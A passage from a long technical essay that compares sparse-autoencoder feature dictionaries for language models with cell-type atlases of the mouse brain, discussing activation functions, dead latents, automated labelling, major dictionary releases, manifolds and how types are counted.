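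JumpReLU separates the two by giving each latent its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 would also leave just the 5 in the example. The penalty is *λ* times the number of active latents. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets this number vary, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Training works by following slopes, but the number of active latents changes in jumps as a threshold moves and is flat in between, which leaves no useful slope to follow. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced this kind of autoencoder, uses an artificial slope near the threshold instead.

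Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU did with the same number of active latents, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because they considered it slightly better than the other methods.

Researchers can also shape the dictionary more directly, as McDougall and colleagues did by penalizing latents that were active too often. A strong version of the penalty removed all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. The resulting dictionary cannot represent any feature that common with a single latent. Like the score of 150 that separates clusters in the mouse atlas, the penalty is a choice that partly determines what kinds of entries the dictionary can have.

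### Latents that do nothing

Many latents stop activating early in training and never recover. Researchers call these dead. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. By that standard, 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The dictionary of 34 million therefore has about 12 million working latents.

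Several methods reduce the number of dead latents. At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues reset their dead latents to point toward activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues started each latent with matching encoder and decoder weights, and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests, but only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest dictionary did. That leaves about 15 million working latents, more than in the nominally larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same second loss and reports almost no dead latents.

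Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that were active on only about one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these latents and concluded that the group was a by-product of training. These latents resemble the noise clusters in the mouse atlas, but the mouse team removed those clusters before publishing a total, while the usual figures for dictionary size include rarely active latents and even dead ones.

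### How latents get their names

After training, a latent is identified only by a number. Researchers named latent 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" after finding that nearly all the texts on which it was most active mentioned the bridge. Templeton and colleagues show the top 20 examples for each latent they discuss.

Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers give the examples to another language model and ask it for a short description. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 about 49 examples for each latent, including weak activations and random text, so that the description would have to fit more than the strongest examples.

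The next step is to score the description. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude only the description, in a new conversation, and had it predict how active the latent would be on each token of 60 new examples. Their score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. McDougall and colleagues used an easier task, in which a model picks out the passages that activate the latent from a shuffled set. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a passage fits the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

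Latents do much better than neurons on such tests. In Bricken and colleagues' study, a human judge rated how specific and consistent each interpretation was on a 14-point scale. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the judge could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and also found the latents easier to interpret. Few of the latents simply duplicated a neuron. For 82% of the latents in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

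A label can score well and still be bad, partly because the examples that activate a latent most strongly are unusual. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script in detail, because software can check whether a token is in Arabic script. Of the tokens that activated the latent, 81% were in Arabic script, but the share ranged from 98% for strong activations to 25% for the weakest. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is also weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, objects that most of this latent's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so naming it after its top examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of the label as a summary of what the latent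 does, but it does not help someone who wants to use the latent as a detector.

Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because the test contained too few other uses of the word to expose the mistake. They expect such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. It is also hard to check whether a latent is active whenever its supposed subject comes up, and Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to do this at scale. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article in several languages, and the latent was strongly active on all of them.

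The most worrying result comes from a control experiment in which Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights, destroying everything it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model's activations. That dictionary's latents had a higher median score on Claude's prediction test than those of the real model. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "file", wherever it appeared, which made them very easy to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the same problem in its title. A high score shows that a latent has a simple description, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

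### Testing a label by changing the latent

Experiments that change the model's activity avoid this problem, because they test whether the rest of the model uses the latent's direction. Researchers can, for example, remove a latent by subtracting its contribution from the activation and letting the model continue. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. In another test, Claude used a latent's description to predict which tokens the latent would make more likely. It was right about 74% of the time for the real model, but no better than chance for the scrambled one.

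The other kind of experiment sets a latent to an artificially high or low value. Templeton and colleagues tried this on a latent that seemed to represent errors in computer code. They first found that it responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When they set it to three times its usual maximum while the model was reading correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on code that did contain an error, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error. These results are much better evidence for the label than a list of examples. They do not show that the latent covers every kind of error, and Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other latents represent errors too.

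A cell type's name, unlike a latent's label, records measured properties. Apart from the numbers, "0279 STR D2 GABA_6" means that this mouse supertype lies in the striatum (STR), has an active gene for the D2 dopamine receptor and releases the chemical GABA. The D2 gene is a marker, meaning it is active in this type and in few of its neighbours, and another laboratory can look for it in another brain with a fluorescent probe. The label "errors in code" is a hypothesis about what a pattern means, and nobody could use it to find the same latent in another model.

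The texts that activate a latent can serve as an independent check on it, much as location does for a cell type, because the autoencoder doesn't take text as input. They are weaker evidence than location, though, because the model computes every activation from the text, and even a scrambled model's activations retain some information about it. But researchers can test what a latent does by switching it on or off within seconds on any input, whereas the work that produced the mouse atlas didn't test what its 5,322 clusters do.

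### The main dictionaries so far

Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method worked on a very small model. They measured a dictionary's quality by replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstructions and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

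It was unclear whether this would work for large models until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from their average. In June, Gao and colleagues reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

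These percentages are hard to compare. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2% on a measure like Bricken and colleagues', but that measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. Deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to compare GPT-4, with the reconstructions in place, to models trained with less computing power. It predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

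Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are private, so outside researchers could not build on most of this work. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded in August 2024 by releasing open dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, including dictionaries for every layer of the two smaller ones. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Training the dictionaries took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

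| Work | Model | Site | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | MLP | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | One late layer | 16 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2, three sizes | Three sites per layer in the smaller two | 16,000 to 1 million |
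| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | Three sites per layer | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models | Every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The later releases cover more models and layers, but their individual dictionaries are smaller than the largest ones from 2024. Google DeepMind's announcement of McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), calls them the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of dictionaries, each with one dictionary per layer, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 36 million latents. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary for GPT-4o with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. It has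 about an eighth as many latents as the GPT-4 dictionary but was trained on more than three times as much text.

Researchers cannot say which dictionary is best because they have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality, as Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 and McDougall and colleagues repeated a year later. The newer dictionaries have some technical advantages. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, in which the first part of a dictionary must also work as a smaller dictionary on its own. McDougall and colleagues also trained some dictionaries further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, because a small reconstruction error can greatly change the predictions if it affects something the model relies on.

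*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the DeepMind team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders. Work on new versions continues elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes one called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse code to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its latents describe a step in the model's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each to study the Qwen3 models. A crosscoder has a single set of latents for activations from several layers or several models. A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each of its latents reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and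 all later ones. Researchers use both kinds of transcoder to trace how a model arrives at an answer.

A feature can persist through many layers of a model, and separate dictionaries will then list it once for each layer, which complicates any attempt to count features. Dictionaries that span several layers address this problem. McDougall and colleagues ran into it when they tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones. Latents from different layers often represented more or less the same concept, so the researchers had to filter out near-duplicates before training.

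## Discrete types, gradients and mixtures

Cells in different places are different cells, so a piece of brain contains a definite number of cells whether or not anyone has classified them. A count can still be wrong, for instance when software draws a single outline around two neighbouring cells in an image.

In a language model, the closest counterpart to an individual cell is an activation. The number of activations reflects only how much text researchers ran through the model. A latent is a direction, and many activations can extend along it by different amounts. The number of directions needed to describe the activations depends on how accurate the descriptions must be and how many directions each may combine.

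An atlas assigns each cell to one cluster, so the clusters' shares of the cells add up to 100%. The GPT-4o dictionary has 64 latents active on each token, so the shares of tokens on which each latent is active add up to 6,400%.

### Clustering as a dictionary with one active entry

Both methods fit the same equation, so the difference between them can be stated exactly. The simplest common clustering algorithm is k-means. A researcher chooses the number of clusters, *m*, and the algorithm starts with *m* provisional centres. It assigns each data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

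Now let the columns of a table *D* be the centres. Describe each data point *x* by a list *f* of *m* numbers, with a 1 in the position of its nearest centre and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying *D* by *f* then simply returns that centre, and k-means looks for the centres and lists that minimize the total of

‖*x* − *Df*‖², where one entry of *f* is 1 and the rest are 0.

A TopK autoencoder minimizes the same total, apart from the fixed list *b*, under looser conditions. Up to *k* entries of *f* can be active, and each can take any positive value. It also fixes each column's length at 1 and computes *f* with an encoder instead of searching for the best choice. The mouse atlas did not use k-means, but its output has the same form as k-means output.

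Consider what happens if only one entry can be active but its strength *s* can vary. For a direction *d* of length 1, the error is

‖*x* − *sd*‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2*s*(*x*·*d*) + *s*²

where *x*·*d* is how far *x* extends along *d*. The error is smallest when *s* = *x*·*d*, which leaves ‖*x*‖² − (*x*·*d*)². The best entry is therefore the one whose direction is closest to that of *x*, however long *x* is. K-means divides space into regions around its centres, whereas this method divides it into cones that spread out from the origin. Two points that are far apart on the same ray now share an entry.

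If several entries can be active, they stop dividing up the space at all. Suppose that the first number in an activation measures how French a text is and the second how much it resembles a question. Here are the best descriptions of four activations, using two k-means clusters or two directions:

| Activation | k-means | One graded entry | Two graded entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Cluster 1 | 1 × French | 1 × French |
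| (0, 1) | Cluster 1 | 1 × question | 1 × question |
| (5, 0) | Cluster 2 | 5 × French | 5 × French |
| (5, 1) | Cluster 2 | 5 × French | 5 × French + 1 × question |
| Total squared error | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

K-means groups the slightly French text with the question because the two points are close together, but the directions group it with the very French text. In the last column, the fourth activation appears under both entries, so adding up the entries' members would count it twice.

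A dictionary can also describe so much because its entries combine. K-means with 1,000 entries has 1,000 possible descriptions. A dictionary of the same size with exactly three entries active at a time has about 166 million possible combinations, even before considering how strongly each entry is active. The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of activation a model has.

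Neither method tests whether the data fall into separate groups, so evidence for discreteness has to come from elsewhere. K-means with *m* = 10 will divide a uniform cloud of points into ten clusters, and an autoencoder will fit latents to it too.

### Sharp borders and gradual ones

Some brain cells fall into clearly separate groups. Neurons are distinct from astrocytes, and the main families of neurons in the cortex are distinct from one another, but types within a family are harder to separate. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2021) used Patch-seq on more than 1,300 neurons. Broad families, such as the inhibitory neurons that express the gene *Pvalb* and those that express *Sst*, hardly overlapped in shape and electrical behaviour. Within a family, neighbouring types often blended into one another. Scala and colleagues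 concluded that neurons form a hierarchy whose main branches are separate but whose finest divisions can be continuous.

In *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs*, Shekhar and Zipursky report that excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the mouse visual cortex form a continuum, with properties that change gradually with depth. They measured 500 genes with MERFISH, including 170 chosen to help tell these neurons apart, so the absence of clear borders between types is unlikely to be due to a lack of relevant genes.

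Gradients complicate the use of location as evidence. In the mouse motor cortex, many clusters of excitatory neurons occupy partly overlapping bands, each thinner than a single layer, according to *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex by MERFISH*. Separate types could produce this pattern, but so could a gradient that an algorithm has cut into slices, because each slice would also lie at its own depth. The mouse atlas's splitting rule can't rule out a gradient either, because it compares two groups as wholes and can separate the ends of a gradient even if there is no gap between them. The close match between cell type and location is therefore better evidence that the atlas captures real differences than that its clusters are discrete.

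Gradients and borders can also occur in the same tissue. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, which maps more than 18 million cells from the fetal cortex, reports that neurons change gradually from the front of the cortex to the back across most areas. However, the change is abrupt between the primary and secondary visual areas by the twentieth week of pregnancy. So there is no general answer to whether cortical neurons are discrete or continuous, and an atlas that uses only clusters will show both kinds of variation as discrete types.

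Some newer methods infer both discrete types and continuous variation within each type. MMIDAS is one of them, judging by the title of its paper listed on the Allen Institute's *Uygar Sümbül* page. Such a method gives each cell one label and a position within that type. This describes a cell in more detail than k-means would, but with much less freedom than a sparse autoencoder has in describing an activation.

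### Types, states and gene programs

A single measurement of a cell can fail to distinguish its type from its current state. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* illustrates this with a children's story in which a minnow and a tadpole each think the other is a fish like themselves, until the tadpole grows legs. Sequencing destroys a cell, so researchers can't measure it again later to see what has changed.

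Biologists have reasons to expect cell identity to have a stable core. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA and the way the cell packs it help determine which genes it can use, and some of these arrangements last for life. Clusters based on gene expression also agree well with clusters based on such marks. However, over the past two decades researchers have found that experience can modify many of these marks, even in mature neurons. Clustering software groups cells by sharp differences, so it tends to miss subtle states but can turn a strong state into a cluster. The Transmitter essay mentions unpublished work in which an algorithm picked out neurons in a seizure state.

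Some researchers used to name microglia, the brain's immune cells, as if they came in fixed functional types. A consensus paper argued that these names obscured how strongly the cells respond to their surroundings. The same paper then described the transcriptomes of neurons as fixed, which the Transmitter essay calls the same mistake.

An experiment on vision shows how hard it can be to separate type from state. Neuroscientists removed both eyes from four mice one day after birth and compared their brains four weeks later with those of four littermates. They used BARseq, a method that reads the RNA of selected genes in intact tissue slices, and got usable data from 9.1 million cells. They sorted the excitatory neurons into 154 types, 70 of them found mainly in the cortex. No type appeared only in the blinded mice, and none was much more or less common across their whole brains than across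 those of their littermates.

The mix of types in particular places did change. In the primary visual cortex, 16 types changed in abundance, more than in any other area, and the mix became more like that of neighbouring areas. The mix matters because cortical areas share most of their types. In a brain studied earlier, a typical type occurred in six to twelve areas, yet the researchers could identify the origin of a small block of cortex 69% of the time using only its proportions of types, compared with 8% for shuffled data.

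The researchers could not follow individual neurons, so these results have at least two possible explanations. The types may be robust, with vision affecting only how many neurons of each type an area has. Or a neuron that would have belonged to one type in a sighted mouse may have changed its gene expression enough for the software to assign it to another. If visual experience can move a neuron from one type to another, the difference between those types looks more like a difference in state. The researchers also chose their 104 genes to distinguish known types, and they acknowledge that they may have missed small changes.

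Shekhar and Zipursky found that depriving mice of vision both induced a state that depends on neural activity and altered the composition of cell types in the upper layers. They describe the two effects as involving separate gene programs, meaning sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together.

A single label is the wrong description of a cell that can run several programs at once. Dylan Kotliar and colleagues developed a method that assumes cells can do this and approximates each cell's gene expression as a sum of programs, weighted by how strongly the cell uses each one. In the notation above, the columns of *D* are the programs and *f* lists a cell's use of them. According to the Transmitter essay, the researchers applied the method to visual cortex neurons from mice that had been in darkness or exposed to light, and found programs related to neural activity both within particular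 cell types and across several of them. One program can thus indicate a neuron's type and another that the mouse has recently seen light.

This is the closest biological counterpart to a feature dictionary, and it suggests that a latent is more like a gene program than a cell type. A neuron lasts for months or years while its states come and go, whereas an activation exists for only one token. In this sense, everything in an activation is a state, and a latent describes part of it. The lasting parts of a language model are its weights and artificial neurons, and a sparse autoencoder does not classify either.

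### A test based on spacing

Cell biologists have one test for types that doesn't depend on gene expression. In the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, neurons of the same type are spaced fairly regularly, in a pattern called a mosaic, and their positions don't depend on where neurons of other types are.

The retina has at least one known mechanism for this spacing. Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay (2024), in *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata*, studied starburst amacrine cells, which come in two types. During development, the branches of one starburst cell touch the bodies of neighbouring cells of its own type and keep them out of its territory. This requires the cell-surface protein MEGF10. Such spacing is unusually good evidence for a type because the grouping comes from interactions between the cells during development and doesn't depend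 on how researchers later classify them.

Francis Crick suggested in 1983 that cell types in the cortex might tile it. Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, prompted by conversations Christof Koch had with Crick decades earlier. The version published in *Cell Reports* in 2025 has the word "evidence" in its title. They used the Harvard group's MERFISH images of the mouse brain, in which each cell already had a cluster label based on its gene expression. They kept only clusters with enough confidently labelled cells and marked out regions of the cortex in which to examine them.

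Their measure, the L-function, compares the number of close neighbours with the number expected by chance. Suppose a type has 100 cells per square millimetre. A circle with a radius of 50 micrometres covers about 7,850 square micrometres, so if the cells were placed at random, a circle around one cell would contain 0.785 others of its type on average. If the actual average is 0.5, dividing it by the density gives an area, *K*, of 5,000 square micrometres. *L* = √(*K*/π) is the radius of a circle with that area, about 40 micrometres. Random placement would give an *L* of 50, the chosen radius, so the lower value means that the cells are more evenly spaced than chance would produce.

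Chance can also produce a low value, so the researchers compared the real *L* with values from simulated patterns. They modelled avoidance as a Strauss process, in which every pair of cells closer than a set distance makes an arrangement less likely by the same factor. A factor of 1 gives random positions, and a factor of 0 rules out close pairs.

In all the inhibitory clusters and most of the excitatory clusters that Wang and colleagues tested, neurons avoided others in the same cluster. This avoidance disappeared when they merged the clusters into supertypes and subclasses.

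A short calculation shows why merging has this effect. Suppose that two equally common types each have *K* = 5,000 and that neither affects where the other lies. In the merged group, half of a cell's potential neighbours belong to its own type and half to the other, for which *K* has the random value of 7,850. The average is about 6,430, so *L* rises from 40 to 45. With ten such types merged, *L* is 49, which would take a great many cells to distinguish from the random value of 50. The effect of merging also shows that cells don't keep apart merely because two bodies cannot occupy the same space. If they did, cells of different types would keep apart too, and the avoidance would survive the merger.

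The test is better at finding clusters that are too broad than clusters that are too narrow. If an algorithm splits one real type into two clusters at random, each half has half the density and half as many close neighbours, so *K* stays the same and both halves pass. A continuum poses the same problem, because if neurons avoid others with similar gene expression, any narrow slice of it could show avoidance. Detecting a false split would also require checking whether the two clusters avoid each other. Retina researchers have done this, and Wang and colleagues cite a study from 2000 that found spatial order within types but not between them. Without this check, avoidance shows only that a cluster is not a blend of several independent types, which is why Wang and colleagues present it as a measure of "purity".

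The images add some uncertainty. Each slice is only 10 micrometres thick, so the analysis flattens a three-dimensional arrangement onto a plane, and some cell labels are wrong. Thicker slices would help, and in *Three-dimensional single-cell transcriptome imaging of thick tissues*, Fang, Halpern and colleagues (2024) extended MERFISH to slices of up to 200 micrometres. Most cell bodies in these slices are whole, and distances can be measured in three dimensions.

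Fang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that inhibitory neurons of the same family tend to form touching pairs in the mouse visual cortex and in two areas of the human temporal lobe, perhaps to help them fire at the same time. This seems to conflict with the finding of Wang and colleagues, but both can be true. The families are much broader than the clusters that Wang and colleagues tested, so the two neurons in a pair could belong to different clusters. Still, the pairs make it unsafe to assume that every group of related neurons spreads out.

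### Circles and curves in language models

A latent works well for a property that is absent or present to some degree, but some properties have a different form. The days of the week repeat, so a model could represent them as seven points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these reconstructions formed circles of days or months.

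They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers changed an activation's position on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly. A circle is one example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface on which nearby points represent similar things.

A dictionary can describe points on a circle without showing that they form one. Seven latents, one for each day, could reconstruct the seven points exactly, and each would have a clear label and pass the usual tests. But the list of latents would not show that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday, and the model's calculation depends on that order.

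It gets worse if every point on the circle can occur. Suppose that the circle has a radius of 1, that *N* latents point in evenly spaced directions, and that only one can be active. A point at an angle *δ* from the nearest latent has an error of sin²*δ*, and the largest possible angle is 180°/*N*:

| Latents on the circle | Largest angle | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.7° | 0.19 |
| 14 | 12.9° | 0.05 |
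| 28 | 6.4° | 0.01 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the largest error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. Training can always reduce the loss by adding another latent, so the number on the circle depends on how many are available in the dictionary. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly. The number of entries therefore doesn't describe the circle, since the same circle can appear in a dictionary as three entries or as 28.

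Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model places line breaks in text of a fixed width. Its activations represent the number of characters already in the current line as a position along a curve. The dictionary divided this curve among a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. However, the dictionary's latents divide up the curve, rather than the model's own neurons, and the researchers learned more by studying the curve as a whole.

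Curves of this kind could take up much of a dictionary. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath modeled mathematically how an autoencoder divides its latents among features of different shapes. Under some conditions, it keeps adding latents to a few common manifolds and learns far fewer features than it has latents. They left open whether this happens in real dictionaries.

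### What could test a latent for discreteness?

Engels and colleagues proposed two measurements for deciding whether a multidimensional feature is a combination of simpler ones. The first tests whether rotating the axes can make the coordinates statistically independent, as they would be if the model had placed two unrelated features side by side. The second tests whether most of the points are close to zero along some direction, which would suggest a mixture of features that seldom occur together. A circle shows neither property, so Engels and colleagues treat it as a single two-dimensional feature.

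These measurements are useful, but they use the same activations that the dictionary was trained on. The spacing test is stronger because the clustering software never received the cells' exact positions. An equivalent test for latents would have to use information that was not used in training.

The test can't be copied by checking whether latents avoid each other, as the latents for Monday and Tuesday do by rarely being active on the same token. Training a sparse autoencoder discourages similar latents from being active together, because using one instead of two makes the code sparser. Latents that cut a smooth curve into pieces would therefore avoid each other as much as latents for separate features. Avoidance between latents wouldn't help distinguish these two cases, whereas avoidance between clusters of cells would be a warning that someone had split a real type.

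The range of a single latent's activation strengths is another clue to whether its feature is discrete. If the feature were simply on or off, activations should cluster near zero and near some typical strength, with few in between. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied doesn't divide this cleanly, since the share of tokens in Arabic script falls as the activation gets weaker. But a feature can be graded and still be separate from all others, so a smooth range of strengths does not show that a latent is part of a curve.

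Changing the activations looks more promising. Researchers could move an activation in small steps from one latent's direction toward another's and watch the model's output. If the output stayed the same most of the way and then switched, the rest of the model would be treating the two as separate. A steady change through sensible intermediate answers would point to a continuum. The experiment on days of the week already shows that positions on a manifold can affect a model's answers. Like the repulsion between starburst cells, either result would show how the system itself treats the difference. It would be weaker in one respect, because the model might never produce an activation halfway between two latents on its own, and its output there could be meaningless.

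### Dictionaries trained on biological data

Biologists now use neural networks to analyse cells, and a few researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on those networks. This makes it possible to compare cell types and latents on the same data.

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, first used simulated gene counts produced by a known chain of hidden variables. The autoencoder's latents recovered the counts and the variables that directly produced them almost perfectly, but individual latents did not represent the original causes at the start of the chain. Older methods such as principal component analysis identified the variables about equally well. The result suggests that a dictionary may list the more immediate patterns in the data and miss what generates them. Few language-model experiments can check latents against a known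 answer like this.

Schuster then studied a network that was trained on human bone marrow cells and summarizes each cell in 20 numbers. The autoencoder had 10,000 latents, of which 5,318 were ever active. An average cell activated 186 of them. Schuster called a latent local if it was more active in one cell type than in all the others, and global otherwise. Of the active latents, 908 were local and 4,410 (83%) were global.

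One global latent tracked the development of red blood cells, which the atlas method would divide into stages. It was also moderately active in some immune cells. Schuster increased this latent in four kinds of cell and examined which genes the network then predicted would be active. The lists differed but were associated with similar processes, including gas transport and ion regulation. Some local latents picked out differences within a type. For instance, one marked cells with signs of ageing among a group of antibody-producing cells.

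These latents look more like Kotliar's gene programs than like cell types, as expected if activations correspond to cell states. It is less clear that thousands of programs exist. The autoencoder found 5,318 directions in a 20-dimensional space, as one would expect if it were cutting a continuous space into small pieces. Schuster deliberately chose a large dictionary, preferring redundant latents to missed ones. The interpretations also rest on the network's predicted gene expression, so they could reflect its errors as well as the cells' biology.

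Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used recordings of neural activity instead of gene expression. They started with POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The mice watched striped patterns drift in one of eight directions at one of five rates, and the model predicted the direction and rate from the neurons' activity. Inserting a TopK autoencoder with 192 latents just before the model's final step lowered its accuracy from about 45% to a little over 40% for both direction and rate, still far above chance.

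The latents were more selective than the numbers in the model's original activation. A typical latent responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90% for a typical original number. Some latents also responded mainly to recordings from one of two genetically labelled kinds of inhibitory neuron, *Sst* or *Vip*, although nobody had trained the model to tell them apart. Removing the latents linked to a property made the model worse at handling that property.

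The cell-type result needs some caution because Freeman and colleagues focused on these two kinds of neuron, out of 13 genetically labelled lines, for being the ones the model distinguished best. A latent might also respond to some peculiarity of the recording sessions in which a line appeared, though the researchers guarded against this by testing their classifier on sessions left out of its training data.

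In this dictionary, a cell type and the direction of a moving pattern are entries of the same kind. An atlas builder would want to separate them, because a neuron keeps its type for life, while the direction changes with the picture. A sparse autoencoder cannot distinguish them because it receives only one activation at a time. Freeman and colleagues could tell which latents tracked a cell type only because other biologists had already defined the types and labelled the neurons.

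## How many types or features there are

The Allen Institute has published two classifications of the mouse brain's cells, one with 5,322 clusters and a later one with 6,721. The extra clusters come from differences in data and method. Researchers choose the size of a sparse-autoencoder dictionary, so sizes vary far more, from a few hundred latents to tens of millions. In both cases, it matters whether the total levels off as the data or the dictionary grows, and whether the extra entries are new types or features, rather than finer divisions of old ones.

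### From 5,322 clusters to 6,721

The later classification combines the 2023 mouse atlas with one that the Macosko laboratory at the Broad Institute built from 4.4 million cell nuclei. That laboratory had found 16 classes, 223 "metaclusters" and 5,030 clusters. The Allen Institute's *New Consensus Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy Available for Download and Programmatic Access* describes how the two atlases were merged in late 2025. The team applied its quality filters to both data sets, which left 7,651,713 cells and nuclei. It then used software to place them all in a common space and repeated the 2023 clustering procedure.

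The totals had already changed once before the 2023 atlas was published. *Single-cell DNA methylome and 3D multi-omic atlas of the adult mouse brain* used an earlier draft of the same classification, with slightly different numbers at every level.

| Level | Draft | 2023 atlas | Consensus | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 32 | 34 | 43 | +26% |
| Subclass | 306 | 338 | 414 | +22% |
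| Supertype | 1,045 | 1,201 | 1,386 | +15% |
| Cluster | 5,200 | 5,322 | 6,721 | +26% |

Every level changed in at least one of the two revisions, first from the draft to the 2023 atlas and then from the 2023 atlas to the consensus. In the first revision, the number of supertypes grew by 15%, while the number of clusters grew by only 2%. The team had hardly any new cells at that stage, so most of the change in supertypes must have come from regrouping the same clusters. In the second revision, the numbers of classes and clusters grew most in proportion, and the number of supertypes grew least.

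More cells tend to produce more clusters, partly because rare types become large enough to detect. Suppose one sampled cell in 1.5 million belongs to a certain type. A sample of 4.0 million would contain two or three of these cells, too few to meet the four-cell minimum applied to most of the 2023 data, but 7.65 million would contain about five. Adding nuclei may also have recovered fragile neurons that the Allen Institute's method tends to destroy. Some of the new clusters are therefore probably real types that the first atlas missed, and others may be subdivisions of types it already had, but the totals alone are not enough to determine how many there are of each.

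Yao and colleagues warned that some of their 5,322 clusters might not be true types, because they had tried to capture every kind of variation in gene expression at the cluster level, including differences in connections, function and state. A cluster can thus be a real and repeatable pattern in the data without being a type. The classifier that reached an accuracy of 0.98 for subclasses had a median accuracy of 0.87 for clusters, so it assigned about one cell in eight from a typical cluster to a different one.

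### Splitters and lumpers

In taxonomy, splitters prefer many narrow categories and lumpers prefer a few broad ones. In *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy*, Agmon and Barth (2024) argue for lumping. Their example is a family of inhibitory neurons that contain the signalling molecule somatostatin. Successive sequencing studies divided this family into 3, 6, about 20, 45 and finally 73 types.

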